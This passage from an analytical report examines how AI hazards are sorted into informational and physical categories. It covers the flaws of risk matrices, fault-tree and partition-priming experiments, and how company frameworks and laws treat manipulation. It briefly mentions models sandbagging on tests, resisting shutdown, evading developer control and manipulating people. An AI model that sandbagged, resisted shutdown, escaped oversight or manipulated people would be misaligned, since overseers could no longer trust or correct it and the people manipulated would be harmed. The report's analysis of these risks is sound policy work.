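| Actual probability | 9% | 2% |
| Actual deaths if it happens | 900 | 1,500 |
| Expected toll (probability × deaths) | 81 | 30 |

The hazard with the lower rating has nearly three times the expected toll. This can happen because the cells are wide enough to overlap. Expected tolls run from 1 (1% of 100) to 100 (10% of 1,000) in the lower cell and from 10 to 1,000 in the higher cell, so a hazard with an expected toll between 10 and 100 could fall in either. Even within one cell, the expected tolls of two hazards can differ by a factor of 100.

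Reversals like this needn't be common. If probability and severity were unrelated, and the hazards were spread evenly over each band on a logarithmic scale, with as many between 1% and 3.2% as between 3.2% and 10%, only about one pair in 24 would be in the wrong order. But if the deadlier hazards all had a probability near 1% and the others all had one near 10%, the tolls in both cells would run from 10 to 100, and the ratings would be no better than chance at putting pairs in order. If most pairs were reversed, like the one in the table, the ratings would be worse than chance.

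Cox (2008) made this criticism of coarse categories famous in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. He calculated that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. When the more severe hazards are also the less frequent ones, he wrote, a matrix can be "worse than useless". AI hazards may well follow that pattern, since chatbots often give wrong answers that do little damage, while a catastrophe would presumably be rare. But nobody has reliable frequencies for AI catastrophes, so we can't check.

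Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the top rating for frequency. The small leak would be rated a medium risk because each spill is negligible, and the large one a high risk. Over a week, though, the small leak loses 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the large one.

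### How should a matrix be coloured?

Cox also worked out which colourings would at least keep the worst risks apart from the mildest. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains his three requirements:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** a small rise in probability and severity can't take a hazard straight from green to red without passing through another colour.
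- **Consistent colouring:** equal risks get equal ratings, as far as possible. Cox enforces this only for red and green, because lines of equal risk slope across the grid and can't follow the edges of its cells.

He assumes that probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and that risk is one multiplied by the other.

A red cell can therefore never share an edge with a green one. If two neighbouring cells both covered probabilities from 0.33 to 0.67, one green for severities below 0.67 and the other red for severities above it, a hazard with a probability of 0.35 and a severity of 0.70 would be red. Its risk would be only about 0.25, lower than the 0.42 of a green hazard with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.65.

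No cell in the bottom row can be red either, because the probability there can be so close to zero that the risk is tiny however severe the harm. The same is true of the left-hand column, where severity can be close to zero. Together, the three requirements leave only one way to colour a 3×3 matrix with three colours.

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | Green | Yellow | Red |
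| **Medium probability** | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| **Low probability** | Green | Green | Green |

A 4×4 matrix also has only one solution, with the left column and bottom row green, the four cells in the top right corner red and the rest yellow. If the rows cover equal ranges of probability, the bottom row covers probabilities up to 25%. A 20% chance of the worst possible outcome would therefore be rated green, and I doubt many people would accept that rating for an AI catastrophe.

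The problem arises because the bottom row extends to zero, so it includes both a one-in-five chance and a one-in-five-million chance. A matrix whose lowest band ran from 0.1% to 1% could have a red cell in that row without breaking the first requirement, provided its severity bands were far enough apart. Cox's result is therefore more a warning about bands with no lower limit than a rule that improbable catastrophes don't matter.

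A reader of the blog who worked on manned spaceflight objected that probability and severity are both uncertain, so nobody should multiply them as if they were single numbers. The blog's author agreed, but replied that many people do, and that the theorem applies to them. Few of them seem to have followed it. JPT reports that most of the oil and gas papers in its review used inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

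The boundaries between bands can also be unclear. In Krisper's example from a car safety standard, one exposure rank covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers situations that an average driver meets once a month or more. It is unclear which rank applies to a situation met six times a year. Choosing the lower rank can halve the work of developing the product, so manufacturers have a reason to argue for it.

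### Does this apply to the two-channel division?

Cox's theorem doesn't apply directly, because "informational-psychological" and "physical-control" aren't ratings. Krisper distinguishes ordinal scales, which rank things, from nominal scales, which only sort them by kind. The two-channel division is nominal, whereas a risk matrix uses ordinal scales. Putting one spam message about tap water in the same category as a propaganda campaign that starts a war therefore doesn't imply that they are equally dangerous.

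Coarse categories distort estimates of risk when someone treats the label as a rating. A safety team might assume that physical hazards are the serious ones and review all of them first. If the 9% hazard in the example was a false health warning and the 2% hazard was an attack on a power station, the team would begin with the hazard that had the smaller expected toll. With only two categories, each one also covers a wider mix of hazards than a cell in a grid of nine or 16, so its label is an even weaker guide to the size of any one risk.

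Cox adds that organisations can't allocate money effectively using a matrix's categories. One reason is that a rating leaves out the cost and effect of the remedy. Suppose a £10 million programme would cut a red hazard's expected deaths from 100 to 50, while a £100,000 programme would cut a yellow hazard's from 20 to 5. The first prevents five deaths per million pounds and the second prevents 150. Knowing which hazard is informational and which is physical wouldn't help with this choice either.

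### What happens to hazards without a category?

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes psychology experiments, published in 1978, on what people do when a list of dangers leaves something out. The experiments used a fault tree, a diagram that divides the ways a system can fail into branches, to show why a car might not start. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus a seventh for "all other problems".

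Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. One group of students saw the full tree, and two groups saw trees with three branches missing. Everyone received a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Since the missing causes could still occur, students who saw the shortened trees should have added those causes' share to "all other problems".

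For example, students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition system, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. In a tree without the first three branches, "other" should have risen to 46.8%, the sum of all four. The table shows the actual results, including those from a later run with professional mechanics.

| Group with a shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
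|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group of students moved only about a sixth of the missing share to "other". They assigned most of the rest to the branches they could still see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

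The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. But the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing. The difference between the groups may also be partly chance, since only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one.

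In a second study, people who saw a shortened fault tree also gave a lower estimate of the overall chance that the car would fail to start. A short list can therefore make the total risk look smaller, as well as distort how it is divided among causes.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People might find it hard to think of causes that aren't in front of them. They might be unsure where a cause belongs, and put a corroded cable under "battery" when the starting branch is missing. Or they might assume the diagram included everything important. Russo and Kolzow found evidence for the first two but none for the third. This suggests telling people to distrust a list won't help much if they still can't think of what is missing.

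The second explanation also makes the students look a little less careless, because if some causes could reasonably go under a remaining branch, "other" didn't need to rise all the way to 46.8%.

Omissions have misled engineers too. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems for its reactor core. Slovic and colleagues describe how a single fire damaged all five because the designers hadn't kept the systems' electrical cables apart. An assessor who multiplied five small chances of failure would have got a reassuringly low number, but it would have been wrong because the calculation left out shared causes of failure.

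Krisper wants organisations to replace risk matrices with fully quantitative methods, but accepts that those methods can also leave out important factors.

A form with headings for informational hazards, physical hazards and "other" closely resembles a shortened fault tree. By analogy, people filling it in would give too little weight to hazards that fit neither kind, such as break-ins and job loss. AI assessors may depend on the list more than the mechanics did, because they don't have 15 years of repairs to remember. But a team that works for months has more chances to notice a gap than a student with a questionnaire. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) share this concern and warn against selectively assessing commonly cited hazards, but their warning is based on argument rather than an experiment.

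### Can splitting a category make it seem more likely?

People's probability estimates can depend on how they divide up the possibilities. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) gives an example. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week may think of two possibilities, yes and no, and start their estimates near 50%. If they are asked how likely it is that the hottest day will be Sunday, they may think of seven days and start near one in seven.

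In the original 2003 experiment with questions like these, 49% of the people who got the second kind of wording gave exactly the equal-share answer, compared with 19% of those who got the first. The wording mattered even when people had some evidence. Among participants who had read part of an applicant's recommendation letter, the median estimate of the chance of success was 40% under one wording and 23% under the other.

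Ding and Feldman repeated four of the original studies with 603 Americans. They call the result "mostly successful", though the effects were weaker and two tests got no consistent support. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. One of the two unsupported tests asked people to choose between options, some of them for real rewards, instead of estimating a probability, so I am less confident that the way possibilities are divided affects what people do as well as what they estimate.

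Related findings are also mixed. In one experiment, people spread their choices of sweets across three bowls, so how the researchers had grouped the sweets affected what people took. One attempt to replicate this result failed, and a later one succeeded.

*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* reports the same bias when an analyst gives people a set of events and asks for the probability of each. The paper suggests that people start by giving every event an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that asking for a range doesn't remove the bias, which also appears in people's upper and lower estimates.

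This could matter a good deal for AI. Suppose an expert would, after careful thought, put the chance that the next major AI disaster is physical at 30%. On a form with three headings (informational, physical and other), she starts from an equal split of 33% and moves halfway towards her considered view, which gives about 32%. A second form splits "physical" into attacks, malfunctions and unrequested actions, so three of its five headings are physical. She now starts at 60% and ends at 45%. The change of headings has raised her estimate by 13 points, although her knowledge is the same.

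The halfway adjustment is my assumption, and real experts might do better or worse, but the fault-tree experiments found an effect in the same direction. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint of the 1978 paper, reports that splitting a branch in two made it seem more important, while adding detail without splitting it made little difference.

A 2014 paper reported that people think an individual event is more likely if it belongs to a larger category, but this finding has held up less well. Participants imagined a 26-sided die with a letter on each side. They put the chance of rolling "the vowel A" at 11% and "the consonant T" at 32%, although both are 3.8%. If this were a general bias, an AI hazard might seem more likely because its category contained many others.

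*The category size bias* (Perfecto, Nelson and Moore, 2018) suggests that the difference arose because some people misread the question. In the replication, most people answered correctly or nearly so, but some gave answers near 20% or 80%, roughly the chances of rolling any vowel and any consonant. The difference disappeared when the researchers asked about the whole category first. Across 11 studies, they replicated three of the original five results but traced them largely to confusing methods, and concluded that the other two were probably false positives. This supposed bias is therefore a poor argument against broad AI categories.

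### Do people agree on which category a risk belongs to?

If two people put the same risk in different categories, the count for each category depends on who did the sorting. The MIT repository's team hasn't tested whether outsiders would make the same choices, but its results give some idea of where sorting is difficult.

Slattery and colleagues classified risks by who or what caused them and put 21% under "other". Some descriptions, such as "damage to political and economic institutions", were too broad to classify. Two coders could also choose the same word for different problems. "Privacy", for example, can mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government is watching people.

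The percentage of cases on which two coders agree can also mislead, especially with only two categories. If each coder randomly labeled 80% of hazards informational and 20% physical, both would choose "informational" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "physical" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% of hazards by chance.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

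kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two coders agreed on 84% of hazards, kappa would be (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. If they instead had seven categories that they used equally often, chance agreement would fall from 68% to about 14%, and agreeing on 70% of hazards would give a kappa of 0.65. The seven-category scheme would therefore have better agreement after correcting for chance, despite its lower raw percentage.

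Even so, coarse categories have an advantage here, because merging categories can raise the percentage of agreement but never lower it. Two people who agree on a subheading must also agree on the heading above it. But if a category is too broad, people may agree only because it holds almost anything. In the study by La Malfa and colleagues, workers chose the same MIT domain for about half of all risks, and a company wouldn't learn much from agreement of that kind.

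### Why use coarse categories at all?

Risk matrices are quick, and people who aren't risk specialists can use them. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes for risk practitioners, says that matrices give timely results in a workshop, keep participants on track and prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. He agrees with much of Cox's analysis but argues that looking at a poorly defined matrix apart from the information that goes into it doesn't reflect how people use matrices. His point is fair, because a group that argues over whether a hazard belongs in the yellow or red cell may learn something about the hazard even if it picks the wrong cell.

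It is harder to show that the discussions lead to better decisions. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve risk management. The Winton Centre, a Cambridge University group, asked members of the public to use a matrix to decide which of two risks was numerically worse. They got seven of 18 comparisons right. The study tested how well people read a matrix, not how well a workshop makes one, but it weakens the claim that anybody can use matrices.

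A stronger defence of coarse bands is that finer estimates would imply more knowledge than anyone has. Even Krisper, who firmly opposes matrices, accepts that coarse scales are easier to judge. People are also bad at knowing how precise their estimates are. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the true value falls outside it in 20–50% of cases. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

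Nobody has experience of AI catastrophes comparable to the centuries engineers have spent building embankments. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend that assessors use broad bands for likelihood and severity, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. If the evidence only narrows the probability of each of two hazards to between 0.5% and 20%, it would be misleading to rank one above the other because an assessor wrote 4.1% for it and 3.7% for the other.

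This also limits Cox's criticism, because bands can only lose information that the assessor had. If she knows that one hazard has a 9% chance of killing 900 people and another a 2% chance of killing 1,500, the bands discard the information that shows which risk is greater. If she knows only that both probabilities lie between 1% and 10%, the bands lose nothing, though she still shouldn't treat the ranking as certain. The same defence doesn't apply to the two-channel division. It has no bands, so an assessor who knows only that one hazard is probably ten times worse than another can't record even that.

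Coarse categories are easy to remember, but people often remember a category through its usual example, and examples that come easily to mind can distort estimates of risk. Slovic and colleagues found that Americans thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. The two newspapers they checked had published more than three times as many articles about deaths from accidents as about deaths from disease. Someone who thinks of physical-control hazards as "AI seizes the power grid" may likewise overestimate the chance of a dramatic takeover and overlook ordinary failures, such as a faulty gauge.

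## What happens when laws and company safety rules treat the two kinds differently?

Safety rules usually begin with a list of hazards, and the list determines what a company has to test for before it releases a model. Weapons and cyberattacks are on almost every list. Manipulation is missing from some, and the rules that do cover it tend to be vaguer.

A risk category can lead a company to change how it trains and monitors its models, as OpenAI did with Astra. In August 2026, while also dealing with the Hugging Face break-in, the company had early evidence that Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity in its safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and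 began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first the company had given at that level.

If Astra had instead been extraordinarily good at changing people's minds, the same rules would have required nothing, because OpenAI removed persuasion from them in April 2025.

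### How persuasion left OpenAI's list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories of catastrophic risk, each with four levels: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats). For persuasion, "medium" meant that a model's writing was about as convincing as a typical opinion piece. "High" meant that it matched a "country-wide change agent", which is a rather vague phrase. "Critical" meant that it could get almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower in every category after safeguards.

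Persuasion was one of the categories in which OpenAI's models scored highest. In 2024, the company rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low for the other three categories. In the persuasion test, GPT-4o's articles weren't more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta version and tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria but didn't explain which ones it failed. The table shows how persuasion might rate on each.

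| Criterion | Requirement | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from AI to severe harm | Passes if a false health warning or a provoked war counts |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Doubtful, because trials measure opinions and small actions |
| Severe | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Passes for a war, but probably not for a stolen election |
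| Net new | Impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Passes for personal conversations with millions of people, but not for ordinary propaganda |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once or can't repair it | Doubtful, because opinions fade and officials can correct rumours |

A strict reader could reject persuasion on two or three of these grounds, but the same reader would have trouble justifying the inclusion of AI self-improvement, which OpenAI does track. A model that speeds up AI research doesn't injure anyone directly, and OpenAI says the possible consequences are hard to predict.

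OpenAI also created a second list, called research categories, for capabilities that don't meet the criteria yet but deserve more study. It includes nuclear threats and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Persuasion isn't on this list either. Leaving it out is harder to justify than removing it from the main list, because the obvious response to a hard-to-measure risk is to study how to measure it.

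Some of OpenAI's criteria came from Meta's safety framework, which then covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Criteria that suit those subjects may not work well for persuasion.

The change divided experts, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) quote several critics in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, objected that persuasion can be very dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the decision a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology feared that companies would drop risks from their frameworks just as their systems came close to posing them. GPT-4o's scores partly support her fear,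 but other risk categories had also reached medium by 2025, and OpenAI kept most of those.

### Can usage rules do the same job?

OpenAI now handles persuasion mainly through rules for its users and models. It forbids people to use its products for political campaigning or lobbying, instructs its models not to manipulate political views, and investigates covert influence operations. An anonymous safety researcher from outside the company told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable. He said manipulation is hard to test before release and is a less clearly defined risk than a chemical attack or a cyberattack.

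A better argument for usage rules is that testing for a dangerous ability is most useful when the developer knows what to do about a bad result. If a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer can train it to refuse. But in the persuasion experiments, chatbots changed people's minds mainly by giving them a lot of information, which is also what a good teacher does. Researchers at Cornell and MIT have used chatbots to make people question conspiracy theories. Training this ability out of a model would make the model worse. Whether persuasion is harmful often depends on who is using the model and why, which a company can see only after release.

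Usage rules have two serious weaknesses, though. They work only if the company can see what users are doing, which it can't with downloadable models such as OpenAI's own gpt-oss, released in August 2025. For such models, a test before release is the last chance to find a problem. And even where monitoring is possible, a company that hasn't measured how persuasive its model is can't easily tell whether it needs ten investigators or a hundred.

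So usage rules are a reasonable way to control persuasion but a poor reason to stop measuring it.

### Google DeepMind went the other way

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for "harmful manipulation". The company told Axios it had developed new tests for this, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*).

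Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps the threshold. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. Before releasing such a model to the public, the company must prepare and internally approve a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The framework recommends the same protection against model theft as it does for CBRN and cyberattacks.

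OpenAI and Google DeepMind both consider how quickly a harm arrives. OpenAI won't track a category of risk if its harm is slow and repairable. Google DeepMind keeps manipulation on its list, but cites the slower harm and society's ability to defend itself as reasons not to require even stricter security. Google DeepMind's approach seems better, because a slow harm may justify lighter precautions, but companies should still look for it.

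Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and doesn't quantify "severe", so outsiders can't tell exactly when a model would cross it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, is positive about the update overall but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability.

A company can test a model for manipulation before release. In a study that Google DeepMind (2026) published in March, researchers recorded people's attitudes and then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group used material without AI, and the other two talked with a model that was steering them, either explicitly or not. The researchers then measured attitudes again and gave participants a chance to act on them. The study examined both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds. However, a study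 like this can't establish that a given shift in attitudes would lead to mass harm.

### Four risks in the European code

The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must assess the most capable models for four risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code defines harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers.

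Signatories of the code must decide whether the listed risks are acceptable before they develop, release or use a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Anthropic and OpenAI backed the code, while Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, according to PPC Land.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of safety rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in Europe and California. It covers all four of the European risks, including manipulation, which is back in the company's rules thirteen months after OpenAI removed persuasion. The older framework doesn't include manipulation, but it still applies, and OpenAI (2026) says it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach.

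Anthropic also has separate legal and voluntary documents. It says its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, includes harmful manipulation. Its voluntary policy is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4. An October 2024 version acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but Anthropic thought this ability to persuade was too poorly understood to make commitments about it.

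OpenAI has put manipulation back in its rules, but without the estimates of the probability and severity of harm, or the three tiers of capability, that it gives for the other three risks. At the top tier for cyber offence, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

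OpenAI's uncertainty about manipulation doesn't fully explain why it has set no tiers for that risk. It wrote three tiers for loss of control, with examples, even though it describes most of them as exploratory. Under the European code, signatories are expected to set measurable tiers for each of the four named risks, so OpenAI will probably have to write some for manipulation too. Until then, reviewers have no tiers for judging whether a model has become too manipulative to release.

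The older framework may also change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the new rules as still in progress. In the August announcement, OpenAI gave cyber capability, monitoring, alignment and security as its reasons and didn't mention persuasion. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the company's safeguards by stage, from research to public release, rather than by type of hazard.

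### What does a threshold of 50 deaths leave out?

OpenAI's newer framework defines systemic risk as a foreseeable risk of severe harm, "including" the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses in a single incident. The word "including" means other kinds of severe harm can also count, but these numbers are the only concrete guide to what "severe" means.

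OpenAI's older framework requires 40 times as many casualties or 200 times as much damage, even on the lowest reading of "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars. OpenAI could therefore treat an attack that killed 200 people as severe under one document but not the other.

A threshold measured in deaths and property damage suits a chemical attack but is harder to apply to manipulation. A campaign that reverses an election result may kill nobody and damage no property. When manipulation does kill, the deaths may not belong to a single incident. If chatbots caused even a 1% rise in suicides, thousands more people would die each year, but they would die one at a time, after separate conversations. Those deaths might not meet the threshold, even though an explosion that killed 51 people would.

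The difficulty of attributing deaths to a hoax makes this worse. Suppose an AI-written hoax about tap water circulates in ten cities, each with about 40 deaths from waterborne disease in an ordinary month. People switch to river water, and eight more die in each city. The monthly count in one city varies by about six through chance alone (the square root of 40), so a rise of eight wouldn't stand out. Across all ten cities, the ordinary count is 400 and chance variation is about 20, so a rise of 80 would be noticeable.

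Investigators would have to combine figures from the cities to see that the hoax had killed anyone. But if a lawyer argued that each city was a separate incident, none would come near the threshold of 50. Whether the hoax meets the threshold therefore depends on how "incident" is defined.

### What do the laws count?

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic. Its threshold is death or serious injury to "more than 50 people", or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Because it includes serious injuries, the law is slightly broader on this point than OpenAI's summary of its own threshold, which mentions only deaths.

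The law also limits what the model must have done. The incident has to involve a model that does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

This list excludes most manipulation, even when it kills many people. If someone used a chatbot to write the water hoax and 500 people died, the incident would far exceed the numerical threshold, but the model would have done nothing on the list. Informational hazards can qualify mainly when they resemble a property crime, since theft includes theft by deception. An unsupervised AI agent that swindled savers out of more than $1 billion would probably count.

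New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 set a threshold of "100 or more people" killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, amendments replaced this with a definition based on California's. The new definition halves the casualty threshold but covers only weapons, certain crimes and loss of control, so it still excludes an ordinary disinformation campaign.

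The EU AI Act covers the two kinds of hazard separately, and in one respect it is stricter about manipulation. Article 5 bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, even one person "significant harm". AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the water or electricity supply, is legal but classed as "high-risk". The EU is phasing in duties for providers of such AI to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

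A ban on manipulation may do less to prevent harm than a set of safety duties, even though it sounds tougher. The supplier of a system that controls water pressure knows what the system is for and must be able to show that it is safe before selling it. Chatbots are not sold as tools for manipulation, so a regulator would usually have to find the manipulation after it had begun. The regulator would then have to show that the system had appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and that they would otherwise have decided differently. Ordinary persuasion remains legal, even if it is very effective.

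The Act doesn't divide systems strictly by channel either. Its high-risk list also includes AI intended to influence elections or how people vote, so an informational system can face the same kind of duties as one that runs a water plant. The general-purpose model that such a system is built on may also have to meet the code's requirements.

The table compares the rules.

| Rule | What counts as severe | Treatment of manipulation |
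|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 framework | Hundreds of billions of dollars, or severe harm to or death of "many" people | Four levels of persuasion |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Outside the framework |
| OpenAI, 2026 framework | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident | Named, but without tiers |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | No number | Exploratory threshold |
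| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion, from one incident | Only through listed conduct, such as theft by deception |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | "Significant harm", even to one person | Banned if it meets several conditions |
| EU Code of Practice | No number | One of four named risks |

### Is informational harm hard to count, or hard to regulate?

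One explanation for the imbalance is that physical harm is easier to count and to trace to a cause. Investigators can examine a pump that added too much of a chemical to a city's water, but they can't examine a voter's mind to find out which message changed it. The companies' reasons mostly support this explanation. OpenAI requires a tracked risk to be measurable, and Anthropic found persuasion too poorly understood to include.

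Physical harm can also be hard to count, which weakens this explanation. For the 2021 storm and blackouts in Texas, BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 deaths, nearly three times the official count, by comparing the number of deaths with the normal number. Manipulation may also be easier to test than a weapon before a model is released. Researchers can have thousands of volunteers talk with a chatbot and see whether they change their minds. They can't test a biological threat by having volunteers build and release a virus, so companies rely on substitutes, such as a model's ability to solve laboratory problems. In both cases, the difficult step is using a test score to estimate deaths.

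The other explanation is that rules about manipulation come close to rules about speech. A government that requires companies to look for "harmful" persuasion has to decide which persuasion is harmful, and that power could be abused in the same way as Russia's broad definition of information security. In the United States, such a rule might also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against part of a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle disinformation and hate speech, because the requirement probably violated the company's own freedom of speech. SB 53 is also mainly a disclosure law, so a section on manipulation could have run into the same objection.

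But it is hard to show that this risk shaped SB 53. California legislators proposed a similar list of weapons, cyberattacks and crimes in an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, seven months before that ruling. They may simply have listed the disasters that worried them most. OpenAI does not give free speech as a reason for dropping persuasion either. The EU also protects freedom of expression, yet it named manipulation in its code and banned some forms of it. This suggests that concern for free speech affects how narrowly legislators write a rule more than whether they can write one.

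Difficulty of measurement is the better-supported explanation for the companies' rules. It explains why the rules are tentative, but it explains less well why OpenAI doesn't even list persuasion as a subject for research. A company may also have a commercial motive, as Etzioni suspected, since a model that is good at persuading people is useful for advertising and sales. Free speech may matter more for the American laws, but the evidence is circumstantial.

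If measurement is the main obstacle, then as studies like Google DeepMind's improve, companies would likely add tiers for manipulation and American legislators would likely become more willing to cover it in laws. If free speech is the main obstacle, better studies would change company rules but not American laws.

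## What could replace or supplement the division?

Researchers have proposed ways to describe AI hazards in more detail than a single label allows. One is to code each hazard on several dimensions, another is to estimate the probability of each step towards a harm, and a third is to look for unsafe commands and the faulty information behind them. Each helps identify defences that the two-channel division obscures. These methods take more work than assigning a label, and there is little evidence so far that they lead to better decisions.

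### Seven questions instead of one

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin describes a risk by its position on seven dimensions:

- **Intent:** is it misuse or an accident?
- **Competency:** does the AI succeed at something people don't want, or fail at something they do want?
- **Entity:** does the risk come from humans, an AI or both?
- **Polarity:** does it come from one agent or from several interacting?
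- **Linearity:** does one step simply lead to the next, or do feedback loops and small failures combine?
- **Reach:** does the harm stay with the people involved in the activity, or spill over to others?
- **Order:** is the harm a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect?

Six of these have two possible values and entity has three, which makes 192 combinations. Chin also uses "variable" where a dimension could take more than one value, and allowing that label for all seven dimensions raises the number to 2,916.

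Some values come with suggested remedies. If a risk is intentional, for example, an AI company can check who its customers are and cut off malicious ones. If it is unintentional, investigators can study why earlier systems failed.

The table codes two cases, the rumour about poisoned tap water and the wrong chlorine dose. It splits the chlorine case in two because either drifting software or a saboteur could lower the dose. Chin's dimensions don't include the channel, so the last row adds it for comparison.

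| Dimension | Rumour | Software drifts | Saboteur lowers the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional | Unintentional | Intentional |
| Competency | Success | Failure | Success |
| Entity | Humans | AI | Humans |
| Polarity | One agent | One agent | One agent |
| Linearity | Linear | Linear | Linear |
| Reach | Spills over | Spills over | Spills over |
| Order | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Channel | Informational-psychological | Physical-control | Physical-control |

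The saboteur matches the hoaxer on all seven dimensions but shares a channel with the drifting software. Grouping the saboteur with the hoaxer is useful to the police, who can look for either of them but not for a software fault. The shared channel is useful to know about because a second chlorine gauge could catch a low dose ordered by either the saboteur or the software. MIT's causal taxonomy would also separate the saboteur from the software, using only three questions.

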